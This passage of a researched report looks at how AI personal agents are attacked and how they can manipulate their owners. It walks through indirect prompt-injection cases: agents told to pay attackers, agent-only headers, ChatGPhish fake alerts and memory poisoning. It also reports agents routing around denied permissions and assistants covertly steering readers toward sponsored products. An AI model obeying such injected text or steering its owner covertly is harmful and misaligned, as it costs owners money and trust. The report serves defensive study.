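These rates are for fixed injections and are far below those of the adaptive attacks described earlier. The trials involved only summaries, so they don't show whether a model with tools would have acted on the injected instructions. The only proprietary models tested were GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance, so the results are weak evidence about agents that run on Claude or Gemini.

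### Google's scan and the security companies' cases

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for hidden instructions in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. Google's staff looked for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge the intent behind them and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep AI away, including one that sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

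Google found that malicious instructions increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all sell protection against such attacks, and their reports mostly describe selected cases. Unit 42 says attackers are now actively using indirect injection. Its main example is a scam advert for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden prompts telling an AI ad reviewer to approve the advert. In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but it says in the text that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an AI reviewer in actual use.

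Unit 42 gives percentages for its wider data but not the number of pages they are based on. Visible text accounted for 37.8 per cent of its injections, compared with less than 2 per cent of Khodayari and colleagues' instances. These figures differ too much for either to be safely generalised to the whole web.

Several of Unit 42's 12 numbered cases tried to make an agent spend money, such as by sending $5,000 through PayPal, donating through Stripe or buying running shoes. Forcepoint reported ten cases in April. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists a PayPal transaction and a Stripe donation link among them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* gives the PayPal amount as $5,000. These look like pages Unit 42 had already described, so adding the two companies' totals would probably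 count some cases twice.

Forcepoint thinks templates shared between websites suggest organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found the same repetition but no evidence of coordination, and people may be copying phrases they have seen elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Zscaler's two cases, from July, are clearer attempts at fraud. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. Hidden text told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site. Both sites used search-engine tricks to rank highly.

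Zscaler ran its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the real one.

### Instructions that only an agent receives

In an October 2026 study, Signals Corps looked only at HTTP headers. The Italian technology site ilsoftware.it reports that Signals Corps examined 217 million responses in a newer edition of Common Crawl and found almost 8,000 sites sending headers addressed to AI systems. Only some of these headers were attempts to manipulate AI, such as one instructing the model to answer "meow". The count therefore doesn't show that injections have multiplied since Khodayari and colleagues found 285 affected hosts.

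A more serious header came from AgentPwn, a research site that tests which agents will follow such instructions. The header contained an instruction to download and run a program, supposedly to fix a security problem. The program was a legitimate security scanner, but a criminal could use the same method to make an agent run malicious code.

Signals Corps also showed that a server can recognise an AI agent from the information it sends when requesting a page, then add a malicious header only to that agent's copy. The page itself stays the same for everyone, so an owner who opened it in a browser would find nothing wrong, and an archive like Common Crawl could miss the instruction too.

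### What the counts imply for one agent

The Common Crawl figures give a rough idea of how often an agent would meet an injection if it picked pages at random. The share of affected pages is

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{124{,}000}.$$

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would read 365,000 a year and meet

$$\frac{365{,}000}{124{,}000} \approx 3$$

affected pages. If it obeyed 3.9 per cent of them, the rate for plain text, it would follow an injection about once every nine years, and the most likely result would be some nonsense in a summary. Attempts to steal data were on only ten pages in the whole collection. Even if all ten were in Common Crawl, the agent would need more than three centuries, on average, to meet one.

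A personal agent reads what its owner asks about, what a search engine ranks highly and what people send, rather than random pages. Its exposure could therefore be lower than the calculation suggests, since the 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates of injection. It could also be higher, because job-listing and shopping sites had higher rates even among popular sites.

Attackers put text where agents will look. One fraudulent page at the top of the search results for a common programming error could reach more agents than thousands of pages that are rarely visited, but it counts as only one page in Common Crawl. Attackers can also email a chosen victim, as in EchoLeak, and none of these scans covers private inboxes.

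The search misses injections in other languages, in disguised wording or in images. It would also not find the attacks described in the previous section, because a fake shop or a forged review can work without the usual phrases. The 9,676 pages are therefore a minimum count for one kind of attack, and they include many harmless protests and pranks.

None of these reports documents an owner who lost money or data because an agent obeyed a public web page. People have tried to make agents pay, and Zscaler's tests show that some models would have done so. But the scans examined only web pages, not what agents did after reading them, so they could not have detected losses. An owner might also not connect a $3 payment with something the agent read that day. To find out how often such losses occur, researchers would need agents' activity logs, payment records and reports from owners.

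## How a page can manipulate the owner through the agent

An owner can also lose money without the agent paying anyone. Suppose an assistant can read and summarise its owner's email but can't send mail, browse or spend. A stranger emails an invoice with hidden text that instructs any AI summariser to list changing a supplier's bank details as an urgent task. The owner asks what needs doing today, sees the task at the top of the list, opens a banking app and sends the next payment to the stranger.

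In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda gave a similar invoice email as a real-world example, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most of the controls described so far would not stop this attack, because the agent is only doing its job of reading a message and answering a question. The owner can already pay the invoice, so the attacker only needs the owner to believe the agent's summary.

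An owner who reads only the agent's summary has little chance of noticing that hidden instructions have altered it. ReversingLabs describes a test in which the security company Forcepoint hid instructions in emails and had AI tools summarise them. The summaries contained invented figures and dates, and none mentioned the hidden text.

### Traps for the person in charge

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) classifies attacks on web-reading agents into six types. These attacks hide commands in what an agent reads, bias its reasoning, corrupt its memory, hijack its actions, cause failures across many agents at once, or use the agent against the person supervising it.

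They call the last type human-in-the-loop traps and expect attackers to build them in several ways. A hijacked agent might send so many approval requests that its owner stops reading them, describe its work in a technical summary that looks harmless to a non-expert, or persuade the owner to click a malicious link. Such traps would exploit approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from reviewing many requests, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice and to do nothing when the system gives no warning.

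Most of this is conjecture, and the paper presents it as a forecast of "future traps". It cites two pieces of early evidence. The first is an incident report in which invisible text made AI summarisers repeat ransomware commands as step-by-step instructions for fixing a problem. Franklin and colleagues think users would probably follow such instructions, but don't report that anyone did. The second is a 2025 paper in which Deng and colleagues argue that injections could make agents put phishing links in their answers.

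The evidence is firmer for the earlier step, in which the page alters the agent's summary. Franklin and colleagues cite a study by Verma and Yadav that tested instructions hidden in the code of 280 web pages. The instructions changed 15 to 29 per cent of the summaries, depending on the model, but not every changed summary would mislead its reader.

Franklin's paper describes human-in-the-loop traps as a "largely unexplored" area. That is more accurate than his statement on X that "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", which The Decoder quoted in *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI agents in the wild*. Researchers have shown that a page can put a false statement into a summary, but that doesn't show that an attacker can wear an owner down with approval requests.

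### A false alert inside an honest summary

Phishing through summaries is the best documented of these traps. Arete's *Google Gemini Flaw Hijacks Email Summaries for Phishing* describes how hidden text in an email could make Google's assistant add a false warning to its summary and direct the reader to a phishing site. On 29 May 2026 the security company Permiso published a version of the attack that works from a web page, so the attacker doesn't have to send the victim anything.

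Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes a test on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers added an instruction to a project's description page, opened the page in Firefox and used a menu command to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice below the summary that someone had connected a new device to the user's account, with a link. The planted text presented the notice as part of the required format for any summary, so the model could follow the attacker's instruction and still do what the user had asked.

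ChatGPT displayed the link as clickable and in the same style as the rest of its answer, with nothing to show that it came from the page. An account warning that would look odd on a stranger's project page could easily pass for a message from OpenAI when it appears in ChatGPT's window.

In a second version, the notice contained a QR code. Scanning it opens the attacker's site on the reader's phone, so link previews, blocklists and password managers on the computer can't check the address. A third version loaded an image from the attacker's server, which revealed the reader's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer. OpenAI's check for addresses that carry information out of a conversation, described earlier, would not catch this one, because the attacker wrote the whole address in advance and it contains nothing from the conversation.

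Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April, and OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce it. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. OpenAI's disclosure programme classed the second report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that someone else had already found much the same problem. The news site The Register reproduced the attack on the day Permiso published it, according to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026). This independent test is useful because Permiso sells security software. But Permiso gives no success rate and reports no victims.

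Barracuda's October research concerns emails sent in a real campaign. In its *Threat Spotlight* (2025), Barracuda had already reported finding malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each message in the new campaign targeted both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. It included a password-protected attachment, which was hard for security software to inspect, and the password to open it. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or stolen login details. A hidden instruction in the message could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent.

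An employee who ignored the email might therefore open it after reading the summary. The sample Barracuda examined also looked like internal mail. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same, and it came from a public-sector domain that spam filters trusted.

This is better evidence of criminal intent than a laboratory demonstration, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article mentions no assistant that obeyed the instruction. Prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims as of May, according to *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise* by the security company Darktrace (2026).

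### A company's note in the owner's memory file

Unlike a false alert, which has to work soon after the owner reads it, a false preference can stay in an assistant's memory for months. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such preferences through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, then asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant saves that instruction, it will still be in memory when the visitor asks for advice weeks later.

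Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Some prompts inserted a whole paragraph of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. They didn't need much skill, because ready-made tools generate the buttons. The toolmakers advertise these as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO is search engine optimisation, the practice of getting a site to rank highly in search results).

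These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted note is hypothetical. The OpenClaw experiments described earlier show that a poisoned memory can change product recommendations, but the attacker used a malicious skill to help.

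This trick gets around a defence that works against many other injections. Developers train models to give the owner's words more weight than a web page's, but the button puts the company's words into the owner's message. As with the copy-and-paste trick from 2023, the owner submits an instruction that someone else wrote.

This differs from ordinary advertising because an owner can recognise an advertisement and discount it, whereas a planted note is presented as the owner's own preference. Few owners would follow the recommendation if they knew where it came from, so it is manipulation by the rough test given earlier. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts the whole site may trust a stranger's comment as well as the company's own claims.

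### Approving without reading

Some attacks work only if the agent acts, and the agent may have to ask its owner first. The owner's approval is a useful check because they know things the model can't see, such as whether they ordered the work on an invoice. Approval can also stop kinds of attack that are new to detectors. Barracuda recommends it for payments and changes to suppliers' details, and Meta's Rule of Two relies on it whenever an agent has all three risky powers.

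But the owner has to read and understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had chosen a setting, informally called "YOLO mode", that lets the agent act without asking. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. At five seconds each, 300 requests would take 25 minutes, and five seconds is too short to understand a complicated command.

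In 31 of the reports, the approval request showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. Running a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Some reports involved both problems. All the reports describe cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval requests prevented damage.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the job. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to reduce approval fatigue.

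Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. According to the same study, agents are designed to look for another way when their user denies a permission. If an owner refuses to let an agent delete a folder with one command, it may ask to use another, and a tired owner may approve the second request. This can happen without an attacker, but Franklin and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who had hijacked the agent could make it do this deliberately.

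Even an attentive owner can be misled. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked did ask for approval, but their explanations repeated the forged record that had fooled them, so the owner was checking the attacker's claims against evidence the attacker had supplied.

### How often people notice

Few experiments measure how often people catch a manipulated summary or a bad approval request. The closest ones study AI summaries and advice that no outside page had tampered with.

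In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They were sceptical of the summaries, ranked them below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were more influential than the reviews about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential. Telling owners to distrust their assistants may therefore do little to reduce the assistants' influence.

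People can also miss that they are reading AI output, which leaves them unable to guard against it. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers asked 2,004 people whether a page of search results had included an AI summary, and 387 (about 19 per cent) answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the label's small type may have been partly to blame.

An experiment on manipulation needs to measure noticing and obeying separately, since people can notice manipulation without obeying it or obey it without noticing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) shows each participant 28 messages from an assistant, 10 of which contain scripted dark patterns (tricks that steer people towards a choice). It separately records how many of the dark patterns the participant flags and how often the participant picks the option the script favours. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*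 (2026) uses an assistant with a hidden incentive and, before revealing it, asks people what they think the assistant was trying to achieve. In both studies the assistant manipulates people over a whole conversation, and a single false line in an otherwise honest summary may be harder to notice.

Two experiments tested approval requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, with 20 people assigned to each of four approval screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, one in order of time and the other arranged by what the agent's actions would add up to, so comparing them isolates the effect of the arrangement. With groups this small, the experiment could miss a small or moderate effect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through 18 actions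 in a simulated day. Some had to allow or deny each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some wrote standing rules first.

Participants in that second study had instructions to answer carefully, and the session took about 15 minutes. Both experiments involved far fewer requests than the hundreds that made users switch approvals off, so they probably show owners at their most attentive.

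### Showing sources and disabling links

One defence is to show where each part of an answer came from. Franklin and colleagues recommend citations that users can check, and labels like those in Microsoft's FIDES could supply the sources. This would work well against ChatGPhish, because few people would have mistaken the account alert for a message from OpenAI if ChatGPT had put it in a box marked "text from this web page". Ordinary software needs to attach the label, because a hijacked model could leave it out or write a false one.

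Showing sources does less against recommendation poisoning, because the planted note came through the owner's input box and a simple label would credit it to the owner. The assistant would need to store with the note the fact that the request came from a link on the company's site. Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, which is sensible but depends on them remembering to do it. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. The explanation could reveal the planted note, but the assistant might equally give a plausible reason that leaves it out.

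Labels can't show what the agent left out, such as a cheaper flight. The search study also suggests that people may not notice small labels.

Software can also turn the links in a summary into plain text and block images from outside servers. That would stop the one-click version of ChatGPhish and remove the QR code, but an owner could still copy an address or call a fake support number. Removing every link would also make sources harder to check. As a reasonable compromise, the software could build its own list of working links from the pages the agent actually opened and disable any others. The link in Permiso's fake alert would then be disabled, while the link to the project page would still work.

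### Better approval requests, and fewer of them

When a model writes its own approval request, a successful injection can change the wording. Suppose the agent asks, "Pay the March invoice from your usual supplier?" A program that reads the payment details directly could show something more useful:

| What the owner needs to know | What the program shows |
|---|---|
| Amount | £1,840 |
| Recipient | An account you have never paid |
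| Source of the account number | An email that arrived today |
| Can you undo it? | Probably not |

The attacker can't rewrite these lines by fooling the model, but the software can only report the information it has. If the attacker has taken over a supplier's real mailbox, the source will look genuine. The software also can't always predict an action's effects. It can count the files a simple command will delete, but a script may do something different each time it runs.

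The agent must not be able to answer permission requests itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate Android phones and found that their responses to permission pop-ups varied with the task and the app that seemed to be asking, instead of consistently granting only what the task needed. The tests covered one agent framework and five apps. The paper proposes a separate layer that would approve well-understood, low-risk requests and send doubtful ones to the user, but says nobody has evaluated this design yet.

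Owners could give each approval request more attention if the agent made fewer of them. The agent could ask only before it pays someone new, deletes something permanently, shares private data or changes its own standing instructions. It could read a public page or draft a reply without asking. Microsoft's experiments with labels and policies, described earlier, suggest that software can interrupt owners less often while still blocking attacks.

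The hard part is deciding which actions are serious. In Walsh's attack on OpenClaw, saving a note about the owner's second email address looked trivial, but it later let the attacker take over the owner's mail. A list of serious actions therefore has to include some that do no immediate harm.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people make permission decisions so that software can decide for them. This could spare owners many requests. But *Let the Agent Do It?* gives a good reason for caution: a system that learns from past approvals may learn the choices of a tired person. The software shouldn't treat approvals as considered decisions if the owner gave them without reading the requests.

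### Checking a payment somewhere else

The safest way to check a payment is outside the agent. If a summary includes new bank details for a supplier, the owner can call the supplier on a number they already had. The attacker may control the email and the summary but probably doesn't control that phone line. The owner's bank can also show the recipient's name and ask for confirmation in its own app. These checks take a few minutes, which is reasonable for a new recipient but would be tedious for every train ticket.

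The channel has to be separate in practice. If the owner calls a phone number given in the email, the attacker may answer. A one-time code sent to an inbox doesn't help if the agent can read the inbox, as Brave's attack on Comet showed. Codes sent by text message may have the same weakness if the agent can read the phone's notifications, as Meta's Muse did on Android.

The owner can confirm a supplier's account number by phone, but the call won't reveal that the assistant recommended the supplier because of a note the supplier had planted. The owner would see the right name, the right account and the agreed price, and approve the payment.

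## How persuasive an assistant can be, and whose interests it serves

That supplier had to plant a note because it had no other way to influence the assistant, whereas the company that runs the assistant can instruct it directly. Developers train the model to rank the company's instructions above the owner's, so the company could promote one supplier for a fee without triggering any defence against injection. How much this matters depends on how far an assistant can change what people believe and buy, which several large trials have measured.

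### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position in the average test condition.

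Talking to GPT-4o changed people's views 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

That study had no human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with people who had experience of persuasion and good reasons to try hard. The four experiments cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, and the team didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The table shows how far each group moved people's views on UK policy, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

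| Human persuaders | Shift in views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their lead over other people grew slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. None of the 275 people in these first tests was more persuasive than the AI average.

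In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When the team recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But an owner may consult an assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

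The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and nobody could lose more than £1. Canvassers might do better face to face, and so might a friend the person already trusts. The trials are strong evidence that current models can out-argue skilled people in writing, but weaker evidence about whether an assistant could talk its owner into a large purchase.

### Facts matter more than personal data

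A personal agent may hold years of its owner's mail, purchases and private worries. Many people fear that a model could use such data to find the argument that works best on each person. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalisation with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
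| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, with open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 points |

The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the second model rated most likely to persuade them. This made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a company or criminal doesn't need the largest models to be this persuasive.

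The personal information included each participant's first rating and their written reasons for it. Some versions also included nine details such as age, gender and political party. No method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point.

This is reassuring about political argument but less informative about personal agents, because the models in these trials had no access to an inbox or a history of past conversations. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that personalisation adds about three points and others finding little or no gain. Personal data may also matter more in shopping than in politics, because a good reason to buy a particular novel depends on what the reader enjoys, while the same facts about a tax can persuade many people.

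The number of factual claims seems to explain much more. In 2025, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. In 2026, the models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the average number of claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

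Many of those claims may be false. In the 2025 trials, fact-checkers and an AI checker rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of trying to persuade, not the reason people are persuaded. When the team told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people.

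Participants were poor at spotting the false claims. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. A model may offer reasons that a person could assess in principle, but few people can check 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes.

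### A shopping assistant with sponsors

The models in those trials argued openly for a position, but a shopping assistant can pursue a seller's interest while seeming to give neutral advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States.

Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chat assistant that ran on one of five leading models. Software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these suited the reader no better or worse than the rest. To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of correct guesses, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

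| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same instructions, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

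Instructing the assistant to persuade made a significant difference, but switching from search to chat alone did not. All five models were about equally effective at following the instruction. Only 22.3 per cent of people reported any bias when the assistant persuaded openly, and 14.6 per cent did when it hid its aim.

The models rarely lied outright. They praised the sponsored books, gave each about 67 more words than the other books, and matched them to what the reader had said. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Those warnings and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book, followed by matching books to the reader. These are only associations, because the models decided when to use each technique. But they suggest that an assistant can steer its owner mainly by underselling the alternatives, which is harder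 to notice than exaggerated praise.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had created real conviction, but many of the books might have suited these readers equally well.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the three persuasive versions, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, it fell by about one point. Most people therefore kept their choice after learning what had influenced it. The experiment tested only books, where a poor choice does little harm, but the same steering could do much more damage with a loan or a pension.

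### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it planned to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Tests began in the United States on 9 February. By 31 August, the advertisements were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

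The advertisements appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that they don't influence answers, that they are labeled and kept separate from the answer, and that advertisers can't see anyone's chats. During the test, OpenAI excluded users it believed were under 18 and kept advertisements away from topics such as health and politics. Free users could also turn off advertising if they accepted a lower message limit.

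OpenAI uses personal data to choose which advertisements to show. Its system matches them to the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, to past chats and memory. The user can switch this off. In material for marketers about its European launch, OpenAI describes the product as a way to be useful in moments that "shape decisions".

If OpenAI keeps its promises, its ads will appear in a labelled box below an answer they don't influence. That is closer to the book trial's paid placement, which had little effect, than to its persuasive assistant. But owners can't check that the answers are independent. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence of independence, because people in the book trial were more satisfied with every version of the chat assistant than with search, including the versions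 that steered them.

Newer formats may bring the advertiser into the conversation. Reuters reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers in September. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as saying in October that it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) reports that it also planned to test picture ads beside the images ChatGPT generates. A sponsored agent that answers questions would combine conversation with a motive to sell, and that combination persuaded book buyers even with a label.

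### What researchers have seen outside experiments

In February 2026, before ChatGPT's advertising had spread, Bengio and colleagues reviewed how people were using AI to influence others. They found documented cases of scams and political campaigns, and many companies had begun putting sponsored content into chats or using AI sales agents. But they found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread, or that it worked better than human-written material. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little sign that people had shared the content widely. Only about 1 per cent of social media posts flagged as misleading counted as AI-generated.

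The review gives several reasons why effects might be weaker outside the laboratory. Delivering a message often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose by being wrong, and they also hear opposing arguments.

These reasons apply less well to a personal assistant. ChatGPT already has more than a billion weekly users, by OpenAI's count, so OpenAI has no trouble reaching people. An owner who asks it which boiler to buy may not ask anyone else. The figure for social media also counts public posts, whereas conversations with an assistant are private, so outsiders would not see a biased answer. The lack of evidence therefore gives reason to doubt large effects on public opinion, but little reason to doubt steering inside private chats.

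A provider could also make an assistant manipulative without intending to. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may reward a model for flattering or misleading the raters.

### When persuasion helps the owner

A strict rule against persuasion would remove some of an assistant's best uses, such as trying to talk its owner out of sending money to a fraudster.

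The best evidence of benefit comes from a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which 2,190 people talked with a GPT-4 model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Bengio and colleagues report that three exchanges reduced belief by an average of 16.5 points and that the effect lasted at least two months. The model responded to each person's own reasons with specific evidence. In their example, someone argues that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the World Trade Center, and the model gives a fact the person can look up, that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, well below its melting point.

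However, the method doesn't depend on the claims being true. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others in which models also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. They also note that some models in their trials made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Whether an owner gains from a persuasive assistant depends on how accurate its claims are and who chose its aim.

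### Labels, tests and the owner's own instructions

Disclosure is the easiest defence to require, but it performed badly. In the book trial, a warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling material as AI-generated has not proved effective against manipulation. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label learns that someone paid to promote one book, but not that the assistant has played down the other four it found.

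Developers can test models for manipulation before release, but disagree about how much priority this deserves. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, and said it would deal with persuasion through other rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

Such tests can miss the problem if they cover only the model. The same five models described books neutrally under one set of instructions and pushed sponsored titles under another. Testers therefore need to examine the finished product, including the company's hidden instructions, and Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of both. An auditor could run the same request with and without a sponsor and compare the answers. This would detect crude favouritism but might miss steering that depends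 on one owner's history.

Owners can also give their own instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that were promoting sponsored products and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all of them. Asking for a table helps because it makes the assistant set out the options side by side. The exception was harmful sponsored products, for which the study doesn't regard educating users as a solution. The defence also depends on the owner suspecting a bias, although an agent with persistent memory could keep the request as a standing instruction. A provider determined to steer people could train its model to ignore such requests.

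Owners who choose the model and run the agent themselves, as OpenClaw allows, avoid the provider's hidden instructions. The model still has any leanings from its training, and it still reads what sellers write. Owners must also do a lot of security work, as OpenClaw's record shows, so this is a poor solution for most people at present.

### A duty of loyalty, and Article 5

The law already requires some advisers to put the client first. A trustee, for example, may not invest a client's money in a poor fund to earn a commission. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data, which would forbid them to design services that work against those people's interests. Under this duty, the provider of the book assistant would be at fault for instructing it to favour sponsors, whether or not a label appeared.

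This duty addresses the cause of the problem better than disclosure does, but it would be difficult to apply. If owners could sign it away in the terms of service, it would amount to another disclosure label. If they couldn't, courts would have to decide how much advertising a free assistant may carry and what counts as the owner's interest, since what people want at the moment can differ from what they would want after thinking about it. Bengio and colleagues raise the same difficulty about training models to promote users' wellbeing.

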